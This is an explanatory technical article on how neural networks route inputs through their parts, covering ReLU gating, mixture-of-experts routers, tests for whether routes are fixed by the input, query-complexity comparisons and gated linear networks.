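# Input-determined and dynamically decided routing in neural networks

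## What routing means in a neural network

Routing in a neural network is the selection of which parts process a particular input. Large networks often have far more parts than one input needs. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models including Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model uses only 3.3 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word), and it may use a partly different 3.3 billion for the next token.

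A mechanism is a part of a network that does an identifiable job. The active set at a layer is the set of mechanisms that help compute the output for a given input, and the route is the sequence of active sets from the first layer to the last. The question is whether the route is determined by the input at the start or decided by the network along the way, based on earlier results. Some estimates of how much a network can compute assume that the route is available in advance. Anyone who tests mechanisms by disturbing them one at a time also needs to know whether disturbing one will change which others run.

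### Layers, neurons and the hidden state

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and produces another. The basic operation multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector of constants $b$, giving $z = Wx + b$. Each entry of $z$ is the pre-activation of one neuron.

Stacking such layers alone would gain nothing, because a chain of linear maps is equivalent to a single linear map. Designers therefore put a nonlinear function after each layer. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$.

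The hidden state is the vector of intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token has its own hidden state, and two sorts of layer take turns adding to it. An attention layer moves information between tokens. Each of its attention heads compares the hidden state at one position with those at other positions (in most language models, only earlier ones), turns the comparisons into weights, and brings over a weighted sum. An MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately: it applies one matrix, then a nonlinear function, then a second matrix. Leaving out some rescaling, one block of a transformer computes

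$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so later layers can still use an early layer's result unless something cancels it.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text concerns France". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features as directions. A layer records a feature by adding a particular vector to the hidden state, and a later layer reads it by taking the dot product of the hidden state with that vector. Two dimensions have room for two features at right angles, which do not interfere with each other, but a third feature must overlap with at least one of them.

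Suppose a two-dimensional hidden state has to represent three features: France, Japan and Egypt. If they are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with France at (1, 0), Japan at (−0.5, 0.87) and Egypt at (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these vectors is −0.5.

| Features present | Hidden state | Read-offs for France, Japan, Egypt | After ReLU |
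|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| France and Japan | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the interference is negative and the ReLU removes it, so the feature is read exactly. When two are present, each is read at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero. This is an example of superposition, which means representing or computing more features than a layer has neurons. It works when few features are active at once.

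Elhage and colleagues found that networks can learn such arrangements through training alone. They gave a small network five features and two dimensions to store them in. When the features varied in importance and nearly all were present in every example, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was present only 5% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. The data were synthetic and the networks tiny, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results apply to real networks.

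A circuit is a small computation carried out by part of a larger network. It can span several layers or use a single neuron. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use the fact that for two features $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ equals 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ stands for "the question asks for a capital", $x_2$ stands for "the country is France", and the neuron's output weights add the direction for Paris to the hidden state, the neuron forms a capital-of-France circuit. Hänni and colleagues prove that a great many such circuits can share the same neurons, again on condition that only a few features are present at once. The number of circuits that fit therefore depends on routing, specifically on how many circuits are active at once.

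### A ReLU layer as a set of gates

A gate is a value that switches a mechanism on or off or scales its output. Every ReLU neuron contains one, since ReLU multiplies the pre-activation by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is not. For a whole layer,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b) = D(x)\,(Wx + b),$$

where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones, the layer's mask. With the mask held still, everything that remains is a linear map plus a constant. The mask does not hold still, however: *Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) stresses that nobody sets these matrices in advance and that they change with the data.

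In a deep network, the mask of a later layer depends on the outputs of earlier layers. For example, a network with inputs $a$ and $b$ might have two first-layer neurons, $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$ and $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, and one second-layer neuron, $\mathrm{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$. If $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, the first-layer pre-activations are 2 and −2, so the gate of $p$ is open and the gate of $q$ is shut. The second-layer pre-activation is 2 + 0 − 1 = 1, so that gate is open too. If $a = 2$ and $b = 1.5$, the first-layer mask is the same, but the second-layer pre-activation is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the second-layer gate is shut. Overwriting $p$ with 0 before the second layer runs can also shut this gate without changing the input. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, it lowers the second-layer pre-activation from 1 to −1.

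Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, extend the description to whole networks by splitting them into paths. A path starts at one input number, passes through one neuron in each hidden layer and ends at the output. It is active only if every gate along it is open. In a network without bias terms, the output is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{\text{paths } p} x_p \, A_p(x) \, v_p,$$

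where $x_p$ is the input number at which the path starts, $A_p(x)$ is 1 if the path is active and 0 if not, and $v_p$ is the product of the weights along it. A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons has 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 paths, and each input picks out its own subset.

The pattern of open gates holds much of what a network has learned. In experiments on small image datasets, Lakshminarayanan and Singh froze the gates from a trained network and trained new, randomly initialised weights with them. The resulting network generalised about as well as an ordinary one. It generalised less well when the gates came from early in training.

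A linear network with the right gates can therefore imitate any ReLU network. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *Make Haste Slowly*. The difficulty is finding the gates. Running the ReLU network and copying its masks always works, but this requires first doing the computation that the gates were supposed to describe. Jarvis and colleagues instead look for a small number of gating patterns that cover the whole dataset, and they find them on simple tasks.

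### Experts and routers

Single neurons make small and numerous gates. A mixture of experts works with larger units. It replaces one MLP layer with many separate subnetworks, the experts, and adds a router that runs only a few of them for each token. In the version that Yoon and colleagues give, the router first computes a score for each of $N$ experts from the hidden state $x$:

$$s = W_r x + b_r.$$

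It then keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Only these run, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of their outputs:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{s_j}}.$$

With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0.1 and −1, and $k = 2$, the first two experts run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The formula in *RouterInterp* (2026) instead divides by a sum over all the experts, not just the chosen ones, which would give weights of 0.64 and 0.23 here. The K3 model in *GC-MoE K3* (2026) picks 16 out of 896 experts for each token and also runs two shared experts every time. Qwen3-30B-A3B picks 8 out of 128 in each of its 48 layers, which allows about 1.4 trillion different sets of active experts per layer.

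Conditional computation, which means running only some parts of a network, chosen according to the input, began as a way to save computation. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) proposed it on the model of decision trees, where each branch taken rules out more parameters. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues made it work at scale in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), using expert layers to bring a language model to 137 billion parameters while running only a handful of experts for each example.

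Besides selecting experts, a network can skip tokens, whole layers, or parts of a layer. *Conditional computation in neural networks*, a review by Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), covers both kinds of selection.

The choice of experts matters little for most tokens but a lot for some. Yoon and colleagues replaced the router's choice in the last expert layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B with 32 sampled sets of the same number of experts, and measured the probability the model gave the next token of a correct solution. On the 79% of tokens where these alternatives were confident on average, the best set beat the router's by 0.2 percentage points. On the 7% where they were least confident, the best set raised the probability from 40.2% to 60.6%. The best of 33 sets will look good however well the router chooses, so the gap is better evidence that the choice matters than that the router chooses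 badly.

The $x$ in these formulas is the hidden state at that layer, not the original input. A router in layer 20 receives a hidden state that the first 19 layers have already modified. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) describes the hidden state as both state and instruction, because it holds the context so far and determines which transformation comes next. The model adds the expert layer's output to the hidden state, as it would the output of an ordinary MLP layer. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) confirms this numerically for two Granite models. The next router therefore receives a hidden state that the previous experts have changed.

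### A lookup that has to wait

Suppose a network has one circuit for each landmark, which writes the landmark's country into the hidden state, and one circuit for each country, which writes the country's capital. The network is asked, "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" The question mentions a capital and the Eiffel Tower but not France. In an early layer, the Eiffel Tower circuit adds the France feature. In a later layer, the capital-of-France neuron receives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and adds Paris. If the landmark circuit had written nothing, that neuron would have received 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and stayed inactive. If the circuit had written Egypt, a different neuron would have activated.

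Here, France is both the output of one lookup and the key for the next. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that a vector that works well as an answer may work poorly as a key.

The question "What is the capital of France, and what is the currency of Japan?" also takes two lookups, but it contains both keys, so the two circuits can run in parallel in the same layer. Someone with a catalogue of the network's circuits could identify both before the network started. For the Eiffel Tower question, they could identify only the landmark circuit, unless they knew where the Eiffel Tower is.

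Someone predicting the route could use a table that lists each landmark's country. A table of ten landmarks would take almost no effort to make. A table of every landmark in the world would have to contain the same facts as the network's own landmark circuits, and looking up a landmark in it would amount to doing the first half of the network's computation.

A trained network may also avoid the middle step by storing "Eiffel Tower, Paris" as a single fact. Trained models seem to use both methods. In Gemma-3-4B, *MicroLens* (2026) finds that the state appears before the capital for cities in the United States, but finds signs of a memorised shortcut for cities elsewhere. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, swapping the hidden state at a city's name usually changes which capital the model gives.

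Routing is input-determined if the route can be read from the input with little computation before the mechanisms run. It is dynamically decided if the route depends on intermediate results and changes when they change. In an ordinary network, the input ultimately determines both kinds of route, because the network does the same thing every time it runs on the same input. Engineers have long had designs of both kinds. *Conditional Computation in Neural Networks for faster models* (Bengio, Bacon and colleagues, 2015) contrasts its method with standout, an earlier method by Ba and Frey that computes a single mask for the entire network from the input. The 2015 method trains a separate selection rule for each layer, which reads the activations of the layer below before picking which blocks of neurons to run.

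## When a route counts as fixed by the input

In an ordinary network, the input ultimately determines every route. Let $h_l(x)$ be the hidden state after layer $l$ on input $x$, and let $S_l(x)$ be the active set at layer $l$. If a router $r_l$ picks that set from the preceding hidden state, then

$$S_l(x) = r_l\big(h_{l-1}(x)\big),$$

and the right-hand side depends on nothing but $x$. One could object that dividing routes into two kinds is therefore an empty exercise.

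The equation is right, but the network's answer is also a function of the input, and nobody concludes from this that the answer is available before the network runs. The equation doesn't specify how much computation it takes to get from $x$ to $S_l(x)$, or whether the same $x$ would have led to a different active set if an intermediate result had been different. Researchers can test these two questions separately.

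### The prediction test

The prediction test measures how accurately the route can be predicted from the input alone and how much computation the prediction takes. Accuracy isn't enough, because running the first $l-1$ layers and applying the router always predicts the route at layer $l$ perfectly. If a small program correctly named the active set at layer 20 for 95% of tokens, using 1% of the computation of the first 19 layers, that would be good grounds for calling the layer's routing input-determined. A program that needed 80% of that computation would not justify the label. No sharp line separates the two cases, so reports of the test should give both accuracy and computation. Memory use matters too, because a predictor can replace computation with a large lookup table, such as one listing every landmark in the world.

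A predictor can be accurate at each layer and still rarely get the whole route right. If it is right with probability 0.95 at each of 48 layers, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole route right with probability $0.95^{48}$, or about 9%. A poor score is weaker evidence than a good one because it shows only that one predictor failed.

The result depends on what information the predictor is given. Ye and colleagues plotted the highest-scoring expert at each of the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B for 500 occurrences of the colon. Colons in Python type annotations, colons that introduce something and colons in clock times followed visibly different routes. A table with one entry per token would give them all the same route. A simple predictor that also used the neighbouring tokens might do well, since a colon between two digits usually belongs to a time. The finding is therefore evidence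 against routing by token identity alone, but it does not show that the network decides the route partway through its computation.

### The intervention test

In the intervention test, the experimenter runs the network on $x$ up to layer $k$, replaces the hidden state $h_k(x)$ with another vector $h'$, and lets the network continue. The input stays fixed, so if a later active set differs from the original $S_l(x)$, the route depends on the hidden state at layer $k$. Swapping France for Egypt in the Eiffel Tower example is one such intervention.

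A replacement vector unlike anything the network produces can disrupt almost any router, so it is safer to use the hidden state from a run on a different input as $h'$. The experimenter should also replace something that the network has computed. Early hidden states still contain the token's embedding, the vector that represents the token when it enters the network, and overwriting the embedding is much like changing the input.

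The experimenter also has to check the right layer. Because an expert router's scores are linear in the hidden state, Ye and colleagues can split that state exactly into a part that determines the scores and a remainder that doesn't affect them. Changing the remainder cannot alter the choice of experts at that layer, but it can alter the choice at the next layer, because the chosen experts process both parts and the next router's scores depend on different directions. Small classifiers trained on the remainder predicted the next layer's top expert about 65–75% of the time, against about 35% for classifiers trained on the part that determines the scores. An experimenter who changed the remainder and checked only the same layer could wrongly conclude that intermediate results had no influence on routing.

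### Five grades of dependence

Routes range from those that never change to those that depend on text the model has already generated. In the table, $T_l$ is a lookup table, and $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ are the tokens generated so far.

| Grade | Active set at layer $l$ | What a predictor needs | Effect of changing intermediate results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: the same for all inputs | $S_l(x) = S_l$ | Nothing | None |
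| Token lookup | $S_l(x) = T_l(x)$ | The tokens and the table | None |
| Early choice, then held | $S_l(x) = r_l(h_k(x))$ for all $l > k$ | The first $k$ layers or a substitute for them | Only changes up to layer $k$ matter |
| New choice at each layer | $S_l(x) = r_l(h_{l-1}(x))$ | Up to $l-1$ layers or a substitute | Can change any later set |
| Choice that depends on written tokens | $S_{l,t} = r_l(h_{l-1}(x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}))$ | The input and the text so far, or a way to predict that text | Can change later sets and later tokens |

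Static pruning produces a constant route. *Do Dynamic Routers Need Memory?* (Lin, Wan and Wang, 2026) describes it as removing layers or parameters before the model runs, so every input goes through the same smaller model.

The network can do some work before an early choice, such as gathering context with one attention layer, but the choice then stays fixed. The theoretical model of conditional rotation circuits makes the stronger assumption that the set of running circuits is known from the start.

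Mixture-of-experts models make a new choice at each layer, and so do many methods that skip layers. Early exit is a restricted form in which the only choice is whether to continue, and computation stops at an intermediate layer once the prediction is confident enough. Lin and colleagues describe this kind of routing as path-dependent because each decision to skip something changes the hidden state that later routers receive. Their method, HeRo, chooses for each token between a layer's full MLP and a small substitute, and gives each router a running memory of earlier routing scores and the resulting changes to the hidden state. On Llama 3.1-8B, HeRo bypassed about 27% of the parameters with no loss of average performance on seven benchmarks. Removing the memory lowered performance, especially on multistep reasoning and code generation, which suggests that a small router cannot easily recover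 the earlier route from the current hidden state.

A router can also receive the hidden state but make little use of it. Glavas and colleagues (2024) compared choosing layers for each token from hidden states with choosing them from learned static vectors, and found that hidden states were not consistently better. A network designed to make a new choice at each layer may therefore still follow nearly the same route every time. Classifying a trained network requires the two tests, because the formulas in the table classify only designs.

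A language model that writes its answer token by token also reads what it has written. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) uses this to simulate a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions its reading heads moved. Before the next step, the attention layers use these records to compute which symbol is now under each head. Which earlier token matters therefore depends on what the model has written.

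Language models often sample each token from a probability distribution. Two runs on the same prompt can then produce different text and follow different routes, so the prompt alone does not determine the route. But if a predictor is given the prompt and the text generated so far, predicting the route at each new token is the same kind of problem as predicting it for the prompt.

### Cases where the tests disagree

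A route can be perfectly predictable and still depend on intermediate results. An on-indicator is a variable inside a circuit that records whether the circuit should be active. Suppose each layer recomputes the indicator $a$ from its previous value:

$$a_{l+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_l - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a_l - 1.5).$$

A value of 0 gives 0, and a value of 1 gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The formula also removes small errors: 0.9 gives 1.3 − 0.3 = 1, and 0.1 gives 0. As long as errors stay small, the indicator keeps its starting value through any number of layers. Anyone who can read that value from the input can predict the circuit's activity throughout. But if an experimenter overwrites the indicator with 0 at layer 5, the circuit stays off from then on.

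The prediction is useful for estimating how many circuits fit into a network, because it gives the number active at once. Researchers who disable mechanisms to find out what they do need to know about the dependence, because disabling one mechanism might disturb the indicator and switch off another.

In the opposite case, the route is hard to predict, but interventions on the main network do not change it. Suppose a separate ten-layer network takes the input and determines every active set for the main network, without receiving anything back. Changing the main network's hidden states would not affect the route, but predicting the route could still take as much computation as running all ten layers.

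Some mechanisms combine two grades. A layer might look up a vector for the current token and multiply it by a gate computed from the hidden state:

$$\text{output} = g(h)\; T[\text{token}].$$

In broad terms, Engram, a memory module for language models, uses token identity to select which vector a layer fetches and intermediate results to set how much of that vector the layer uses. For the token "Paris", its table always returns the same vector, but the gate might be 0.9 in a sentence about France and 0.02 in one about the Trojan War. A single label would hide this difference and require an arbitrary threshold for deciding whether a mechanism with a gate of 0.02 belongs to the active set.

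### The address function

The query model in complexity theory gives a way to measure the value of choosing each step based on earlier results. In this model, an algorithm computes a function of an unknown string of bits by querying one bit at a time, and its complexity is the number of bits it queries. An adaptive algorithm chooses each query based on the earlier answers, while a non-adaptive algorithm fixes all its queries in advance.

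The address function shows the difference. Mande, Sanyal and Sherif (2021) define it in *One-way communication complexity and non-adaptive decision trees* on two groups of bits, address bits and data bits. The address bits form a binary number, and the output is the data bit at that position. With three address bits, there are eight data bits, numbered 0 to 7. If the address bits are 101, binary for 5, the output is data bit 5.

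An adaptive algorithm makes four queries: the three address bits, then the one data bit they select. A non-adaptive algorithm must query all eleven bits. If its list of queries left out data bit 5, it would get the same answers on two inputs with address 101 that differ only in that bit, even though the correct outputs differ. The same argument works for every other data bit, and for each address bit if we use inputs where the two data bits it chooses between have different values. Mande and colleagues state the general rule that a non-adaptive algorithm needs $n$ queries if the function is defined for every string of $n$ bits and depends on all of them.

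With $d$ address bits, an adaptive algorithm needs $d+1$ queries, while a non-adaptive one needs $d+2^d$. For ten address bits, that is 11 queries compared with 1,034. *Nonadaptive quantum query complexity* (2010) proves that even quantum algorithms with a bounded chance of error need a number of non-adaptive queries proportional to $n$, the number of input bits, for such functions.

These figures do not carry over directly to the prediction test. A non-adaptive algorithm fixes its list of queries before it reads any of the input, so the list is like a constant route. A predictor, however, can read the three address bits and immediately identify which data bit the adaptive algorithm will need, so the adaptive algorithm's route counts as input-determined under the prediction test.

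The route becomes harder to predict when the address is the result of a lookup. Suppose each of eight cells holds the number of another cell, and the route starts at cell 0 and follows these numbers. If cell 0 holds 5 and cell 5 holds 2, the third cell on the route is cell 2. In the query model, nobody can be sure of this without reading cells 0 and 5, so predicting the route takes the same reads as following it. The Eiffel Tower question has the same structure, and France corresponds to the number in cell 0.

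Adaptivity helps much more on some problems than on others. In *Power of Decision Trees with Monotone Queries*, Amireddy, Jayasurya and Sarma (2023) study algorithms that may ask any monotone question, such as "Are at least four bits equal to 1?" The answer to a monotone question can never change from yes to no when more bits become 1. The alternation of a function $f$, written $\mathrm{alt}(f)$, is the largest number of times its output can flip as input bits change from 0 to 1 and never back. They prove that an adaptive algorithm needs $\lceil \log_2(\mathrm{alt}(f)+1) \rceil$ queries, while a non-adaptive one needs $\mathrm{alt}(f)$.

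For example, suppose the task is to decide whether the number of 1s among seven bits is odd. The output flips each time another bit becomes 1, so the alternation is 7. An adaptive algorithm can find the number of 1s by repeatedly halving the range. It first tests whether there are at least four, then, depending on the result, whether there are at least two or at least six, and so on. There are eight possible totals, so three tests are enough, whereas a non-adaptive algorithm needs seven.

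For other problems, adaptivity brings no benefit. *Adaptivity Gaps for the Stochastic Boolean Function Evaluation Problem*, by Hellerstein, Kletenik and colleagues, compares the expected cost of the best adaptive and non-adaptive strategies when bits are random and differ in how much they cost to read. A non-adaptive strategy reads the bits in a fixed order but may stop once the answer is determined. If the question is whether any bit is 1, the best strategy is non-adaptive and stops at the first 1. For some other classes of function, the non-adaptive cost is higher by a factor that grows almost in proportion to the number of bits. However, storing an adaptive strategy can take exponential space, whereas a non-adaptive strategy is an ordered list of bits, several of which can be read at once.

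### Running every branch

Someone who still thinks the distinction is empty could propose rebuilding the network without midway choices. Where the original chooses between branches $A$ and $B$, the new network runs both and selects afterwards:

$$y = c\,A(h) + (1-c)\,B(h),$$

where $c$ is 1 if the original would have chosen $A$ and 0 if it would have chosen $B$.

If the rebuilt network postpones all selection to the end, each further binary choice doubles the number of branches, so ten successive choices need up to 1,024 branches. Across all ten stages, the rebuilt network runs up to 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 pieces, while the original runs ten.

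Selecting after every stage avoids the doubling, so ten choices require only 20 pieces. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the equivalent would be to run all 128 experts at each layer and discard 120 of the results, which is 16 times the expert computation. But each stage then works on the output selected at the previous stage, so the network still decides its route midway and does extra computation as well.

Rebuilding the network changes which operations the hardware performs, but both versions keep the selector $c$, and overwriting $c$ changes which branch reaches the output. A branch multiplied by zero does not contribute to the output, so it is not in the active set.

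### Oblivious computation

Theorists call a computation oblivious if it reads and writes the same sequence of locations for every input of a given length, though the values it writes can depend on the input. *Towards Optimal Separations between Quantum and Randomized Query Complexities* (2019) draws a similar contrast between programs that read their variables in an oblivious order and decision trees, which can read them in a different order on each path.

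The simplest way to make a program oblivious is to read the entire memory at every step and keep only the entry it needs, but other methods take much less work. Pippenger and Fischer proved in 1979 that an oblivious Turing machine can do in about $T \log T$ steps what an ordinary one does in $T$, up to a constant factor. For a million steps, the logarithm is about 20. A fixed schedule can therefore remove data-dependent choices without the exponential work of running every possible branch.

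A transformer without experts or skipped layers is close to oblivious in this sense. It performs the same multiplications for every input of a given length, and the input changes only the values being multiplied. The choices appear in the values of its gates and attention weights, so a network with a fixed schedule of operations can fall under any grade in the table.

*Positional Attention* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis et al., 2024) goes further and makes the attention weights depend only on position, so each token collects information from the same places with the same weights, whatever the data. The paper compares this design with a group of $N$ machines that compute separately and exchange messages in rounds, where the data can determine what each machine sends and to which others. A transformer with positional attention can approximate $R$ such rounds to any desired accuracy in $2R\lceil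 \log_2 N \rceil$ layers. For 1,000 machines and three rounds, that is 60 layers. The proof sends the messages through a Beneš network, a fixed arrangement of links that can deliver them in any order.

Fixed attention is also enough for models that write intermediate tokens. Li and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers*, simulate any Turing machine with attention that reads only from fixed distances back. They store the tape's contents in queues that move past fixed reading points, so the model reads a symbol when it reaches one of these points and doesn't have to search for it. For a machine with $k$ tapes and $s$ cells of memory, each simulated step requires on the order of $s^{6k/K}$ written tokens, where $K$ is the number of attention heads per layer multiplied by the number of layers. With two tapes and $K = 6{,}000$, this factor is at most 2 for any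 memory of up to $2^{500}$ cells. The written tokens still depend on the data, although the relative positions the model reads from are fixed.

These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. In experiments by Back de Luca and colleagues, positional attention handled unfamiliar kinds of input better than standard attention when the underlying algorithm relied only on position. Both did poorly on a task that required the model to find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what came after it. Back de Luca and colleagues suggest that good weights for such a task are hard for a positional transformer to find because the positions that must communicate change with the input. Because both models did poorly, the experiment cannot show that the fixed pattern was the cause.

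## Gated linear networks, where the input sets every gate

In gated linear networks, the gates that set the route are computed from the input, either directly or by a second network, and never from the activations they multiply. Overwriting those activations therefore cannot change a gate, so the intervention test shows no dependence of the gates on them. The result of the prediction test depends on how much computation the gates require, which ranges from one dot product per gate to a full run of the second network.

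### Two inputs and two hidden units

The path formula for ReLU networks also applies here:

$$\hat{y}(x) = \sum_{\text{paths } p} x_p \Big(\prod_{l} g_{l,p}(x)\Big)\Big(\prod_{l} w_{l,p}\Big).$$

Here, $g_{l,p}(x)$ and $w_{l,p}$ are the gates and weights along path $p$. The weights help determine the gates in a ReLU network, but not in a gated linear network.

Suppose the first hidden unit computes $2x_1 + x_2$, the second computes $-x_1 + 3x_2$, and their output weights are 1 and 2. The first gate opens when $x_1 \geq x_2$, and the second opens when $x_1 + x_2 \geq 0$. There are four paths:

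| Path | Product of weights | Contribution for input (4, 1) | Contribution for input (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, first unit | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 | 0 (gate shut) |
| $x_2$, first unit | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | 0 (gate shut) |
| $x_1$, second unit | −1 × 2 = −2 | −8 | −2 |
| $x_2$, second unit | 3 × 2 = 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Output | | 7 | 22 |

For the input (4, 1), the second unit computes −4 + 3 = −1. The gate is open because 4 + 1 is positive, so this value passes through unchanged. A ReLU would replace it with 0, and the output would be 9.

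Where both gates are open, the output is $7x_2$. Where only the second is open, it is $-2x_1 + 6x_2$. The network is nonlinear overall, but linear in the input as long as the gates stay the same. The output is also a linear function of the four weight products, so fitting them to data is ordinary linear regression.

### Ways to compute the gates

The simplest gates are random. Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Decoupling Gating from Linearity*, start from the fact that the weight vector of a ReLU neuron does two jobs: it determines whether the neuron is on and what value it produces. Their Gated Linear Unit (GaLU) uses a separate vector for each job:

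$$g_{w,u}(x) = \mathbf{1}[x \cdot u \geq 0]\,(x \cdot w).$$

The first factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training changes $w$, while $u$ keeps its random starting value. Gradient descent could not train $u$ anyway, because the gradient with respect to it is zero.

This makes GaLU networks much easier to analyse. To memorise $m$ random examples with $d$ inputs each, a GaLU network with one hidden layer needs about $m/d$ units, or roughly one trainable weight per example, ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier guarantee that Fiat and colleagues cite for ordinary networks requires about $m^2/d$ units. With 5,000 examples and 100 inputs, the two figures are 50 and 250,000. In their experiments, however, ReLU networks also needed only about $m/d$ units, so the gap reflects the limits of existing proofs rather than the networks' capacity.

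In *Gated Linear Networks*, Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019) use the input to select weights instead of switching units on and off. Each neuron has a few half-space tests, which check whether $z \cdot v \geq b$ for the input $z$, a random direction $v$ and a random threshold $b$. A neuron with four tests stores 16 weight vectors, one for each possible combination of results, and uses the one that matches the input's results.

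Each neuron in this design outputs a probability. It converts the previous layer's probabilities $p$ to log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, takes their weighted sum and converts the result back. If the previous layer outputs 0.9 and 0.6, the weights (0.5, 0.5) give 0.79 and the weights (0, 1) give 0.6. The conversions cancel between layers, which leaves

$$p_L(z) = \sigma\big(W_L(z)\,W_{L-1}(z)\cdots W_1(z)\,\sigma^{-1}(p_0)\big),$$

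where $\sigma^{-1}$ converts to log-odds and $\sigma$ converts back. Each matrix depends on $z$ alone.

Every neuron predicts the final answer and corrects its own selected weights, so training does not pass error signals back through the layers. Similar inputs tend to select similar weights. Veness and colleagues found that, on a standard test of learning several tasks in sequence, the network forgot about as little as one trained with a method designed to prevent forgetting. The design generalises PAQ, a family of data-compression programs. According to *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017), gating was originally meant to save computation, but it also lets the network represent more functions.

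A second network can supply more complicated gates. In the deep gated networks of Lakshminarayanan and Singh, an ordinary ReLU network, called the feature network, reads the input. A value network of the same shape has its own weights but uses the feature network's masks as its gates. The feature network's deeper gates still depend on its own earlier activations, so gating decisions are still made partway through the computation, but in the feature network instead of the value network.

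*Deep Networks Learn Features from Local Discontinuities in the Label Function* (Banerjee, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by making the gating network linear, so every gate, however deep, tests whether the original input lies in a particular half-space. The value network takes a constant vector as input, and its output is the sum of the weight products along the open paths.

These gates are learned, so gates can change during training and still be input-determined whenever the network runs. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network with 80 gates on 30,000 points labelled by a decision tree with 15 half-space tests. They measured how far the gates' boundaries were from the tree's, on a scale where unrelated boundaries are typically about 1.41 apart. The closest gate to each test was about 1.2 away before training and within 0.1 afterward.

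### Kernels from shared gates

A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. In kernel regression, the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of the training answers, and the kernel determines the weights. Fixed gates make it possible to write down the kernel of a deep network.

The neural path kernel of Lakshminarayanan and Singh is

$$H(x, x') = (x \cdot x')\,\Lambda(x, x'),$$

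where $\Lambda$ is the number of paths from any one input number that are active for both $x$ and $x'$. In the example above, (4, 1) and (1, 4) have a dot product of 8 and share one active path from each input number, through the second unit. Their kernel value is 8. The kernel value of (4, 1) with itself is 17 × 2 = 34, because both units are open.

During training by gradient descent in very small steps, the vector of errors $e$ on the training examples changes as $\dot{e} = -Ke$, where $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that $K$ is a constant times $H$ if the gates are fixed, the starting weights are random and independent of the gates, and the layers are infinitely wide. The inputs and the overlap between the active parts of the network for different examples then determine how quickly the network learns and how it generalises.

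In an earlier paper, *Deep Gated Networks*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020) use this overlap to study depth. If two inputs share half of their open gates at every layer, they share only about 0.1% of their active paths after ten layers. Lakshminarayanan and Singh argue that extra depth helps training at first because it makes examples less similar, and so easier to fit separately. At a fixed width, however, depth also increases the random variation in the kernel, which eventually makes training harder.

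Li and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Globally Gated Deep Linear Networks*, simplify the gates further. Their network has $M$ gates, which all hidden units share. Each unit has a separate set of incoming weights for each gate and adds up the results from the open ones. For $L$ infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel is

$$K(x, x') = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{M}\, g(x) \cdot g(x')\right)^{L} \frac{\sigma^2}{N_0}\, x \cdot x',$$

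where $g(x)$ is the list of gate values, $N_0$ is the number of inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the weights before training. With on/off gates, $g(x) \cdot g(x')$ is the number of gates open for both inputs. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and the inputs share three of ten gates, the gates multiply the kernel by 0.3 with one hidden layer and by 0.09 with two.

The number of gates also limits how many random examples the network can memorise. For sufficiently wide layers, Li and Sompolinsky put this memory capacity at

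$$N_0 \binom{M+L-1}{L}.$$

With 100 inputs and ten gates, this is 1,000 examples for one hidden layer and 5,500 for two. These figures are for memorised examples, not circuits computed in superposition.

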